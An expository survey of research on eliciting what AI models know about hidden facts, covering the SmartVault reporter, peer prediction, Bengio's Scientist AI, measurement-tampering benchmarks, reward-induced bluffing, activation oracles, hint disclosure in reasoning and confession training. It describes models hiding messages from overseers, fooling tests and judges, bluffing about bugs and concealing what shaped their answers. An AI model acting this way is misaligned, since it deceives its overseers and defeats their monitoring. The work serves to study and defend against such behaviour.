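Christiano and colleagues also wrote that if they had to use a powerful model before this problem was solved, they would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and reject a plan if any of them reported tampering. If each of ten reporters independently had a 20% chance of being a direct translator, there would be an 89% chance of having at least one. But reporters trained in similar ways share inductive biases, so all ten could be simulators. The rule would also reject safe plans if some reporters had learned to raise alarms for reasons other than tampering.

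## Does it help to score answers about hidden causes by what they predict?

Trainers who can't check an answer about a hidden cause may still be able to check something that the answer helps to predict. For example, a model's statement that a bearing is worn should help someone forecast the next alarm, a vibration sensor's reading or another mechanic's opinion. Trainers can then score the statement by how accurate those forecasts are. Beliefs that predict the same observations still get the same score. Trainers also face a problem that they don't have with ordinary forecasts, because they want "the bearing is worn" to mean that the bearing is worn, but any signal that carries the same information is equally useful for prediction.

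### Betting on a hidden variable through its indicators

Prediction markets need questions with clear answers, which are often narrower than what people want to know. In *Latent variables for prediction markets* (2023), the pseudonymous writer tailcalled suggests letting traders bet on the broader question through several narrow ones. For example, a market on when AI will code better than people could combine four indicators: a benchmark result, a win in a programming competition, a declaration by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, and a 50% fall in the number of software engineers.

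The market treats the indicators as independent given a hidden variable h. It therefore gives the results x₁ to xₙ the probability

Σ_h P(h) · P(x₁ | h) · … · P(xₙ | h).

A trader can change the probabilities of h or the links between h and the indicators. Either change alters the joint distribution of the indicators. Once all the indicators have resolved, the trader receives the logarithm of the new probability of the actual results minus the logarithm of the old one, so nobody has to decide what h was.

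Suppose three indicators each resolve "yes" with probability 0.8 if h is "yes" and 0.2 if h is "no". A trader raises the probability that h is "yes" from 0.5 to 0.7.

| Indicators that resolve "yes" | Probability before the bet | Probability after the bet | Trader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.36 | +0.33 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.30 | +0.22 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.18 | −0.27 |
| 0 | 0.26 | 0.16 | −0.49 |

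The logarithmic score is strictly proper, so traders expect to do best by moving the market to the joint distribution they believe in. This reveals their belief about h only if the joint distribution determines that belief, so the proposal recommends at least three indicators.

Traders can also contribute knowledge about the links alone. In one of tailcalled's examples, a trader believes that Belarus would invade Ukraine only if it knew Russia would win. The trader can raise the probability of an invasion given a Russian victory, and lower it given a Ukrainian victory, without having a view on who will win.

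The meaning of h comes entirely from the indicators and their links, so adding indicators can change it. The proposal presents this as an advantage, since a market about war over Taiwan could adapt if the likely form of an attack changed. But trainers who want to know whether a particular diamond is safe need a question that stays fixed. More indicators make h less subjective, but they define it as whatever the indicators have in common. If all of them were judgements by bloggers who rely on the same newsletter, the market could closely track the newsletter's claims even if those claims were wrong.

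In a later review, tailcalled was less enthusiastic about the proposal, having come to doubt the value of eliciting information as such, and suggested that people may instead need a way to trace outcomes to their root causes.

### Answers that help a second model

Many entrants in the Alignment Research Center's contest proposed a similar score for the SmartVault's reporter. A second model would use the reporter's answers for a task such as guessing the predictor's activations, predicting later observations or defeating the vault's sensors. The more the answers helped, the more reward the reporter would get.

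Suppose the video always shows the diamond, but in half of the cases a thief has faked the picture. The predictor's activations differ between the two kinds of case, and the second model predicts which kind each case is. A direct translator's answers reveal the kind, so the second model can reach a squared error of zero. A human simulator outputs "safe" every time, which leaves the second model with an error of 0.25. A simulator could vary its answers by using the activations as random numbers, but a second model with little computing power might be unable to infer the activations from those answers.

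However, a reporter can score well without using words in their ordinary sense. If it swapped "safe" and "stolen" in every case people can't check, its answers would be just as useful, because the second model could learn to swap them back. The reporter could also hide information in its wording. If it has 20 places where it can choose between two synonyms, it can send any of about a million messages without changing the apparent meaning of its answer.

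Questions that people can't answer provide another hidden channel. Suppose there are 20 such questions, and the true answer to each is "no" 99% of the time, independently of the others. Truthful answers carry about 1.6 bits of information in total, while a reporter that uses the answers as a code can send 20, so a reward for usefulness would favour the code. The Alignment Research Center thought such channels would essentially always exist, so it gave only honourable mentions to proposals that left them open.

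Other entrants tried to close these channels by restricting answers to a few options and requiring them to be consistent with one another. The reporter would then have to describe a single coherent world, but it could still choose which one. If people would find 1,000 different stories about a burglary equally plausible, the choice among them can carry about 10 bits. People's observations often don't settle whether anyone tampered with the camera, so the reporter might answer that question in whatever way best encoded its message.

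The Alignment Research Center did not know whether a reporter could do this with manageable computation. It called the possibility a substantive additional assumption and awarded prizes to proposals that only this counterexample defeated. Even if no hidden code is possible, the theorem by Friedl and colleagues does not rule out a reporter that answers honestly throughout training and follows a different rule outside it.

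### Scoring answers against other answers

Trainers could instead compare an answer with answers from other people or models. The simplest method rewards agreement, but this can discourage honesty. Suppose thefts happen on 10% of nights, and two guards each form an impression that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. A guard who has the impression of a theft should put the chance of a theft at 31%, and the chance that the other guard has the same impression at 38%. If the other guard reports honestly, the first guard is more likely to match that report by saying "no theft".

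Peer prediction pays for making the other answer more predictable. One version uses the score

log P(other answer | this answer) − log P(other answer).

The guard who suspects a theft now expects 0.037 points for saying "theft" and −0.036 for saying "no theft". Saying "theft" has the higher expected score because it gives the scorer evidence that a second report of theft is more likely than usual.

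*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses this score to train language models. One model's answer is the source and another's is the target. A third model, the expert, estimates the probability of the target answer before and after seeing the source answer. The source answer's score is the increase in the target answer's log probability. The researchers then train a model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones.

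One experiment started with an 8-billion-parameter model that had been deliberately trained to be less truthful. Peer prediction restored most of the lost truthfulness, even with an expert of only 0.135 billion parameters. The method also resisted deception better as the size gap between the expert and the other models grew. Language models that judged answers directly did worse than random guessing when they faced deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. These results are encouraging for cases where only some models lie, but they are weaker evidence about mistakes that all the models share.

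Qiu and colleagues also prove that if everyone starts from the same probabilities, honest answers form an equilibrium, meaning nobody can gain by being the only one to change strategy. No other equilibrium gives anyone a higher score. If starting beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when the pool of models is large enough and their beliefs are representative. But other equilibria can score equally well. For example, if everyone swapped "yes" and "no", and the experts adjusted their expectations, the answers would predict one another just as well as before.

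In Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, people give their own answer and predict how others will answer. They earn points for accurate predictions and for giving an answer that turns out to be more common than the group predicted. Suppose 30% of experts call a painting a forgery, but predicted on average that 15% would. "Forgery" earns log(30/15), or 0.69 points, while "genuine" earns log(70/85), or −0.19. This encourages honesty because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. Someone who suspects a forgery should therefore expect "forgery" to be more common than the group predicts.

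### Markets that never learn the answer

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, use the last forecaster in a market as a substitute for the truth. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and state a probability. After each forecast, the market closes with some fixed probability. If the last forecaster gives outcome i a probability of rᵢ, someone who changed the market's forecast from q to q′ earns

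Σ_i rᵢ · log(q′ᵢ / qᵢ).

The last few forecasters receive a flat fee instead, because they have too much influence over the final forecast, or too little information arrives after they forecast.

If the forecasters' private evidence is independent given the truth, each additional person makes it harder for an earlier one to mislead the last. For example, if each person's evidence is right 80% of the time, a bound proved by Srinivasan and colleagues implies that, after 21 more people, a forecaster's expectation of the final forecast is within 0.01 of their own belief. Honest forecasting is then nearly the same as predicting the last forecast. With enough people in between, honesty is strictly best, provided that everyone else is honest, shares the same starting beliefs and reasons correctly.

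These methods can also have uninformative equilibria, in which answers have nothing to do with anyone's evidence. If a method pays for agreement, the guards can earn the maximum by saying "no theft" every night. Peer prediction pays nothing for this, since a constant answer doesn't help predict another constant answer. A self-resolving market also pays nothing if everyone keeps stating its opening forecast, whatever evidence they have. One person wouldn't gain by being honest while everyone else gave such fixed answers, but people earn more on average if everyone is honest. Srinivasan and colleagues note that tests of such mechanisms have been limited, with mixed results.

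Raters can also coordinate on something informative that isn't the truth. Suppose the other raters all report a shared impression that matches the truth 80% of the time, and both answers are equally common. A model that knows both the truth and the impression earns 0.69 points on average by reporting the impression and 0.19 by reporting the truth. Qiu and colleagues argue that better-informed models have an advantage because they can help an expert predict other people's mistakes. But if the model's answer already describes the shared impression, adding the truth doesn't improve the prediction of the other raters' answers.

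### "X is true" as an explanation for "A wrote X"

The same issue arises in the Scientist AI, a design by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and his nonprofit, LawZero. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) introduced the design, and Bengio and colleagues gave it a detailed mathematical form in 2026. Most disputed claims appear in the Scientist AI's training data only as "A wrote X", so the predictor needs some other way to learn how probable X itself is.

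The proposed solution is to treat the truth of a written statement as a hidden variable. Whenever the data contain "A wrote X", a component called the explainer must include "X is true" among the possible causes. It can add others, such as a motive to deceive. The predictor estimates the probability of each possible cause and learns from how well these causes account for the data.

For example, suppose ten laboratories all report that a compound is toxic. Each would report this with probability 0.9 if the compound were toxic and 0.1 if it weren't, and both possibilities are equally likely beforehand. A predictor that treats toxicity as a common cause of the reports gives all ten together a probability of 0.17. A predictor that treats them as ten separate coin tosses gives them a probability of 0.001. Using the common cause makes the reports about 180 times as probable, so training rewards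 the predictor for using it.

The predictor doesn't have to treat every claim in its training text as true. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, imagine an internet full of claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model would learn to repeat the claim. The Scientist AI is supposed to infer that the people making the claim are mistaken, because false beliefs explain those texts better than a flat Earth does when the rest of the evidence points to a round one.

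Two assumptions by Bengio and colleagues connect this hidden variable to the truth:

- **Assumption 4.10, factual latent dominance.** With enough data, the most probable causal models typically give hidden facts a central role in explaining the observations, although they may also include variables for what people say.
- **Assumption 4.11, adequate natural language semantics.** With enough suitable data and computation, the predictor doesn't confidently exclude the intended meaning of the statements that matter, except where the data logically warrant it. If a meaning remains ambiguous, the predictor expresses the ambiguity as uncertainty.

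They support the first assumption by arguing that facts usually cause beliefs, which cause statements, and that a single fact can explain statements from many sources. They support the second by pointing to the reuse of words. "The compound is toxic" has to fit with paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements, and a predictor that gave the phrase a hidden meaning would need a longer description to explain how all these uses fit together. They say developers must test both assumptions, for instance by checking whether the predictor gives consistent answers to paraphrases and to questions about facts and claims.

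They also acknowledge that the design doesn't fully solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because the network might have beliefs that it can't express in words, and these would never appear in the explainer's statements. They argue that their safety result doesn't need a full solution.

In a 2025 talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio described the remaining gap as mostly harmless. He argued that with enough data and computation, the predictor might fail to report something it had learned, but people could trust any answer it gave with high confidence. Whether they could depends on what the words in the answer mean. If "the diamond is safe" has come to mean that people would judge it safe, more computation will only make the predictor more accurate about people's judgements. When an audience member asked what might be hard, Bengio said he couldn't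 completely rule out that the meanings of hidden variables would drift. He suggested testing whether they match the meanings an ordinary language model would give.

### Can a passive predictor learn causes?

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an online critique, objects that a system can't find the correct causal model without making causal assumptions or taking actions. A commenter replied that some assumptions are easy to justify, such as that causes generally come before their effects and that people usually use causal language correctly. The critic answered that a system relying on the second assumption would merely index what people already know.

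The critic is right that passive records leave many causal questions open, but the predictor's data can also include the results of medical trials and other experiments run by people. Where those results leave two theories equally plausible, Fornasiere and colleagues want the predictor to average over both instead of choosing one. The objection still matters for questions that nobody has tested, and for deciding whether a predictor's variable represents a fact or only what people believe about it.

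Experiments are needed to show how much this matters in real networks. *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80,000 Hours, 2026) reports that LawZero plans to train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. LawZero also plans to adapt existing models, which would be faster but lose the mathematical guarantees. According to the article, critics doubt that the approach would be as technically solid in practice as in theory, or that it would arrive before other systems had moved far ahead.

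### When raters share an impression

A small example shows when records can reward including a variable that represents the truth. In each case, a diamond is equally likely to be present or missing. Three raters watch the same video and share an impression that matches the truth 80% of the time. Each rater reports this impression correctly 95% of the time, and their reporting errors are independent.

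The raters' reports alone identify the wrong hidden cause. The reports of any two raters have a correlation of 0.81, so the three-indicator formula implies that each rater matches the hidden cause 95% of the time. This is correct if the hidden cause is the impression. But someone who took the hidden cause to be whether the diamond is present would greatly overestimate the raters' accuracy, since they match the truth only 77% of the time. When all three say "present", that person would be 99.99% sure the diamond is there, but it is missing in 20% of such cases.

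Now add an instrument, such as a scale under the pedestal, that is right 90% of the time and whose errors are independent of the raters'. The scale matches the impression when both are right or both are wrong:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

A model can therefore leave out the truth and represent the scale as an instrument that detects the impression with 74% accuracy. Given the impression, the scale adds no information about the raters' reports, so this simpler model reproduces the whole joint distribution exactly. No score based on these four records can favour a model that includes the truth over one that doesn't, however many cases there are.

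A second instrument can distinguish the two explanations. Suppose a laser sensor is also right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent of the scale's and the raters'. If the impression were the only hidden cause, the two instruments would have a correlation of 0.23 (0.48 × 0.48), since each has a correlation of 0.48 with the impression. Their actual correlation is 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8).

| Pair of records | Actual correlation | Correlation if the impression is the only hidden cause |
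|---|---|---|
| Two raters | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| A rater and an instrument | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Two instruments | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Assuming more accurate instruments doesn't fix this. For the two instruments to have a correlation of 0.64, each would have to match the impression 90% of the time, but then its correlation with a rater would be 0.72 instead of 0.43. No single hidden variable with two states can produce all three correlations, so the model must include something else that affects both instruments.

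Including the truth as a separate variable also changes the forecasts. Suppose the raters all say "present" and the scale reads "missing". A model that uses only the impression still gives a 74% chance that the laser will read "present". A model that includes the truth gives 35%, or 88% if the scale reads "present". When the raters agree, leaving out the truth raises the expected squared error of the laser forecast by about 0.05.

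### What the training data must contain

This works only if some evidence bypasses the raters and at least two pieces of it concern the same case. A million cases with only a scale, plus another million with only a laser, would still fit the impression perfectly. The instruments must also fail independently. If the scale and the laser shared a faulty computer, their correlation might reflect its errors, and the model could learn a variable for those errors instead. Trainers can't rule this out from the correlation of 0.64 alone. They need to know how the instruments work, or to add instruments that fail in different ways.

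The number of such cases matters too, because Bengio and colleagues suggest a prior that favours causal models with short descriptions. Under such a prior, each extra bit of description typically halves a model's starting probability. In the example, keeping the truth separate from the impression improves the prediction of the laser by about 0.19 bits per case. If the separate variable took 1,000 extra bits to describe, about 5,300 cases with both instruments would be needed to offset the added length. Weak instruments require far more data. At 60% accuracy, the correlation between their readings would be 0.04, while a model with only the impression would predict 0.014. Just distinguishing these two figures with reasonable confidence would take about 6,000 cases.

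Even a model that represents the truth and the impression separately can swap their names. It could use "the diamond is present" for the impression and "what the instruments detect" for the truth without changing its predictions of the records. Reusing words might make this swap less likely, as Bengio and colleagues expect, but that would rely on an inductive bias toward simpler descriptions.

Some direct records of the fact can help fix what the name refers to, as long as the people preparing the data don't confuse a measurement with the fact itself. They can safely record "the scale detected a diamond" when that happens. But if they record "the diamond is present" whenever the scale detects one, they train the predictor to repeat the scale's mistakes.

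A predictor could also remain uncertain about what "the diamond is present" means. Suppose it has only the scale, which reads "missing" while the raters all say "present". If the phrase refers to the truth, the chance that the diamond is missing is 69%. If it refers to the impression, the chance is almost zero. A predictor that gives the two readings equal weight reports about 35%, enough to stop a cautious plan. But if it gives the correct reading a weight of only 5%, it reports 3.5%, and a safety rule with a 5% threshold would let the plan go ahead. More records of the same kind wouldn't change these weights, because both readings predict them equally well.

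The data therefore also need cases where the truth and its likely substitutes differ, with reliable labels for the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows this for truth probes, which are formulas that researchers fit to a network's activations to detect whether something is true. When the fitting data contained only cases where the truth determined the prescribed answer, a probe couldn't distinguish the truth from that answer, and tests on similar cases didn't reveal the problem. A probe fitted to a mixture of contexts, including labelled examples where the two differed, recovered the truth perfectly from the main model's final layer. That probe was also fitted to more data, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the mixture.

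Such evidence is easy to imagine for some hidden facts. Developers could record a diamond's weight, how it reflects a laser and the result of a later inspection. Evidence of a person's intentions, which Bengio and colleagues list among the things nobody can observe directly, is much harder to obtain. A confession, a diary and a friend's testimony may all repeat the story the person tells about themselves. The predictor would then have to apply to motives what it learned about truth and opinion from cases like the diamond, and developers would have no score to check whether it had done so correctly.

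## What do language models say about hidden facts when only checkable answers were rewarded?

Two models get the same training score if they give the same answers wherever trainers can check. To find out what a model says elsewhere, researchers choose facts they know and keep those facts out of training. They can then tell whether the model is honest about them, but real trainers couldn't do this for facts they don't know.

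### Confidence that trainers can score

Trainers can use outcomes to score a model's confidence in its answer if they know the correct answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where each answer depends on two paragraphs of evidence. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. One reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The other also subtracted the squared error of the model's stated confidence.

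The second reward works like the earlier payment for recommending an action and forecasting its success. The model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating its real confidence. Not every strictly proper score would ensure this. With a logarithmic score, an answer with an even chance of being correct would receive an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would receive 0.

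The table compares the two rewards on HotpotQA and on six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers.

| Model | Correct, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Correct, other questions | Calibration error, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
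| Rewarded for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Rewarded for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model rewarded only for correctness seems to have given confidence near 100% for every answer. If it always gave 100% and was right 63% of the time, its calibration error would be 0.37. The same calculation gives 0.46 on the other questions.

The gain on HotpotQA comes mainly from the reward, and prompting explains little of it. When Damani and colleagues told this model to reason about its uncertainty, its error fell only to 0.34, while the model trained with the Brier term had an error of 0.09 even without such reasoning. Training never scored the model's confidence on the other questions, so the gain there reflects a favourable inductive bias. The error on those questions is still large, at 0.21. Training on mathematics problems gave similar results,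 with the Brier term cutting the error from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics and from 0.49 to 0.25 elsewhere. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also using the confidence that a model states about its reasoning.

### Tampered measurements

Even the unfamiliar questions in that experiment had answers that someone could look up. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) studied cases where the available measurements can be wrong. One of their four benchmarks represents the SmartVault as short Python programs. A vault starts with a diamond, a protector and a robber each run code, and three measurements check the vault's shine, hardness and printed description. In one program, the robber swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock and other code makes the vault report the right shine and description, so all three measurements still indicate a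 diamond after it is gone.

The training data contained 5,000 simple programs, on which the measurements were always right, and 20,000 harder ones. On 10% of the harder programs, all three measurements were wrong. The detection methods could use the measurements but not the diamond's real location. Roger and colleagues then tested how often each method scored a real diamond higher than a fake one, where 50% would be chance.

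On the diamond programs, four methods beat the simplest baselines, though the paper's text and summary table give different accounts of how close they came to a classifier trained on the truth. Another benchmark used stories about AI systems that had to earn a profit but might deceive an auditor instead, and treated GPT-4's judgements as the truth. The best method, though still far from perfect, learned to recognise cases where the measurements contradicted one another, then looked for similar signs where they all agreed. Classifiers fitted to the model's activations on the trusted stories did worse than chance, usually rating the fake successes above the real ones. On a third benchmark, about functions that pass their tests but are wrong, no method came close to a classifier trained on the truth.

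Training did not reward these classifiers for telling real successes from fake ones, so the differences between benchmarks come from inductive bias. That bias helped on one task and favored the wrong answers on another. Trainers who didn't know the truth could not have told whether it was helping.

### Models trained to make mistakes on cue

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) looked for correct answers in the internals of models they had trained to sometimes give false ones. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it mentioned Bob. One such mistake was to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

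The researchers then fitted linear probes to the models' activations, using only prompts with Alice. A probe could learn to detect either the correct answer or the answer the model was about to give, because these were the same in all its training data. On prompts with Bob, the two differed, and probes on the middle layers mostly followed the correct answer. The best method recovered 89% of the difference between untruthful and truthful performance. It recovered 75% when the researchers fitted it only to Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones. In that second test, it scored a true case above a false one about 79% of the time, compared with 53% for a probe trained on Bob's answers and 87% for one trained on the truth.

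Labels were important. Two methods searched all the data for a consistent true-or-false distinction without using labels. They recovered only 15% and 36% of the difference on Bob's hard questions, even though the researchers used the true answers to determine which side of the distinction meant "true".

The probes' training data rewarded both readings equally, so their success depended on a favourable inductive bias. The truth may also have been unusually easy to extract from these models. They still had to answer correctly whenever Alice appeared, so training encouraged them to keep computing the truth. A model that was never rewarded for the truth might not compute it.

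### When reward teaches a model to bluff

The false answers in those experiments came from labels the researchers wrote. In *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026), false answers emerged from reinforcement learning. Suppose a model must decide whether a program has a bug. It can answer "buggy" and give an input on which the program fails, which a checker can confirm, or it can answer "correct", which no set of tests can fully confirm. Rewarding "correct" whenever the tests find no failure also rewards it whenever they miss a bug.

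Suppose a model earns a reward of b for answering "correct" and r for giving a valid failing input, which it finds with probability p when it tries. On a buggy program, an honest attempt earns pr on average, so bluffing by answering "correct" earns more if pr is less than b. For one of the code models, p was 0.735, so if b is 1, r must be more than 1.36 for honesty to have the higher expected reward.

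Bottman and Oblomkov tested this prediction on two code models and on a task of judging whether a statement follows from given rules. They counted a run as collapsed if the model gave the honest verdict in at most 20% of the cases where bluffing was possible. No run with pr above b collapsed.

Just below that threshold, honesty could still recover if training improved the model's attempts. With pr at 95% of b on the logic task, honesty fell in all four runs and then recovered to between 68% and 85%. The researchers also tested a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, at the model's initial success rate. The two rewards were worth the same at the start, but the lottery didn't give more reward for better attempts, and honesty collapsed in all four of its runs.

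Rewarding "buggy" too much caused the opposite mistake. With pr at three times b, the code models labeled only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct after 100 steps, down from 80% and 74% before training.

These are clear effects of reward, but the models that collapsed on the logic task still represented the truth. In ten collapsed models, a linear probe fitted before the training gave a statement that followed from the rules a higher score than one that didn't 92% to 99% of the time. But the scores had shifted, and the probe misclassified 55% to 98% of the statements that didn't follow when it used its original cutoff. To correct the cutoff, trainers would need some cases where they knew the truth. Bottman and Oblomkov had such cases because they had generated the problems and could check every one exactly.

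### Asking for an ideal evaluator's answer

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tests whether a model trained with imperfect evaluators, each described to it, can give the answers that suit a better evaluator. In its arithmetic experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. If the user was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for saying so and s for agreeing. If the user was right, it received at least 1 for agreeing and 0 for objecting. The value of s varied evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, and the prompt labeled it as the evaluator's "suggestibility", from 33% to 100%. At test time, the label was 0%.

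| Training | Problems on which the model wrongly agreed | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

About half the users' answers were wrong, so the models without correct labels agreed with nearly all of them. The model already did this before training. The averages for correct labels don't show that the model learned to follow the label in six of the nine training runs and never stopped agreeing with users in the other three.

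The reward explains much of this result. Without a label, agreeing with a wrong answer earned 1 on average, the same as correcting it, so the model had no incentive to change. With a label, correcting the user earned more whenever s was below 1, that is, for labels below 67%. The 0% label was new, but it only extended a range in which correcting the user already earned more. The reward also depended on the true sum in every case. If trainers can't discover a fact, they can't create training cases in which telling the truth about it earns more.

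The paper's other experiment required the model to generalize further. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on political writing with four kinds of slant, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and labelled each example with its slant. They then asked for unbiased responses. An AI judge rated 64.8% of the resulting pairs even-handed, compared with 49.8% after the same training without labels. No training example had the unbiased label, so this improvement reflects what the model had already learned about the meaning of "unbiased". The original model scored 82.0% with the same request, so the labels recovered just under half of what was lost in the slanted training. The AI judge came from the same family as the model that wrote the training data.

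The Alignment Research Center had worried that a model would imitate a somewhat better evaluator who could still be fooled. Neither experiment tests this, because people can easily check simple sums and political balance.

### Reading answers from activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It resembles the SmartVault reporter, but it can read the internal states of a general language model. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such oracles on about a million examples with known answers. The oracles had to answer questions about the instructions the other model had received, answer yes-or-no questions such as whether a statement was true, and supply the words just before or after a passage.

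Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models whose secrets the researchers already knew. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, had trained a model to play a version of the game Taboo, in which it gives hints about a secret word without saying it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 models of this kind, each with a different word. Their oracle had not been trained on activations from models fine-tuned to keep secrets, but it identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, a model followed an encoded instruction that it had learned not to reveal. The oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the earlier methods.

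An oracle might succeed by reconstructing the other model's prompt instead of reading its knowledge. To check this, the researchers fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people, then gave them only a person's name. Oracles for three open models correctly named details such as favourite food about 14% of the time, up from about 5% without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) uses another check, in which the oracle reads activations from identical words that follow different text. If its answers change appropriately with that text, it must be using more than the words.

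Training rewarded the oracles for correctly answering questions whose answers the researchers knew. The oracles' success with secrets is therefore evidence of a favourable but weak inductive bias. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles often guess wrongly and don't express uncertainty. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model* (2026) tested four oracles and found them correct on 17% to 65% of samples. Fine-tuning an oracle can also give it blind spots for particular concepts (*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, 2026).

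*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona within the model instead of a separate reader, so that the persona has direct access to the model's internal states. Both approaches are easiest to test with secrets that people can plant and understand, such as a word or an instruction, and much harder to test with something the model has discovered but people have not.

### Do models disclose why they gave an answer?

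A model's reasons can also be hidden causes. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning may leave out what determined the answer. Researchers test this by adding a hint to a question, such as a note that a professor favours option B. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues tested whether models disclose the hints they use. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), they found that Claude did so as little as 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reinforcement learning on outcomes improved disclosure modestly at first, then the gain levelled off. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also cites their finding that when training led models to exploit a misleading signal more often,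 the models didn't admit it more often.

Rewarding only the final answer gives no reason to expect full disclosure, because a model that copies a hint gets the same reward whether or not its output discloses the copying. The early improvement in disclosure must therefore be a side effect of training, and later work suggests that it depends heavily on the training data.

In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, for 800 steps on different kinds of tasks. They rewarded only correct answers and the required format. Another model, the monitor, then read the trained models' reasoning and judged whether a hint had influenced each answer. The score, taken from *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan, Wang and colleagues, multiplies the share of influenced answers that the monitor flags by the share of uninfluenced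 answers that it does not flag. Random guessing scores at most 0.25.

| Training data | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds of task | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The first column somewhat exaggerates the early gains, because it takes the best result from each period and some of that will be luck. But the pattern matches the earlier finding, and the differences between datasets show that rewarding correct answers doesn't automatically produce the improvement. The improvement also didn't simply follow from greater ability, since models often became more capable without becoming easier to monitor.

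Xiong and colleagues linked the gains to more uniform responses and more attention to the prompt. They didn't find that answers depended more on the written reasoning. A model that pays more attention to its prompt may mention a hint more often, but this wouldn't necessarily make it more open about other influences.

Other tests give reason for caution about models' written reasoning. *Lie to Me* describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, solving 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. *RFEval* (2026) compared differently trained versions of the same models and found that reinforcement learning can make their reasoning less faithful. The written reasoning of OpenAI's Astra, a more recent model, contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than that of earlier models, according to its system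 card, quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*.

Trainers can change how a model learns from its reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) used arithmetic problems with hints, 75% of which were correct, so a model could get about 75% of the answers right by copying the hints. Four modified training methods made the models mention the hints more often than ordinary reinforcement learning did, and made the answers depend more on the written reasoning. These gains come from changing the training process, since a score for the final answer alone would still be the same whether or not the model mentioned the hint.

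### Rewarding a confession

Trainers can also reward disclosure directly. OpenAI researchers trained GPT-5 to perform a task and then write a separate report on whether it had followed its instructions. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, they added this step to 25% of the training. They rewarded the report only for honesty, and admitting a failure didn't reduce the reward for the task.

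*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why training models to confess might work even with a judge that can be fooled. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, so it gets more reward on average by cheating. If it could also fool the judge of its confession half the time, lying would get an average reward of 0.5. But showing exactly how it cheated might convince the judge 90% of the time, for an average reward of 0.9.

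In one experiment, the model had to write sentences with prescribed numbers of words, and a weaker model that was bad at counting judged both the sentences and the confession. The model learned to fool the judge by putting the required number after each sentence, whatever its real length. The judge became worse at detecting failures in the writing, but the confessions became more accurate, eventually approaching 100%.

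Reward produced this effect, and the judge didn't need to know in advance whether the model had complied. But the judge could verify a failure once the confession identified it, much as a checker can confirm that a given input makes a buggy program fail. The judge couldn't do this for a confession about a fact that nobody can verify, and the theorem by Friedl and colleagues still doesn't determine how the model would answer in that case.

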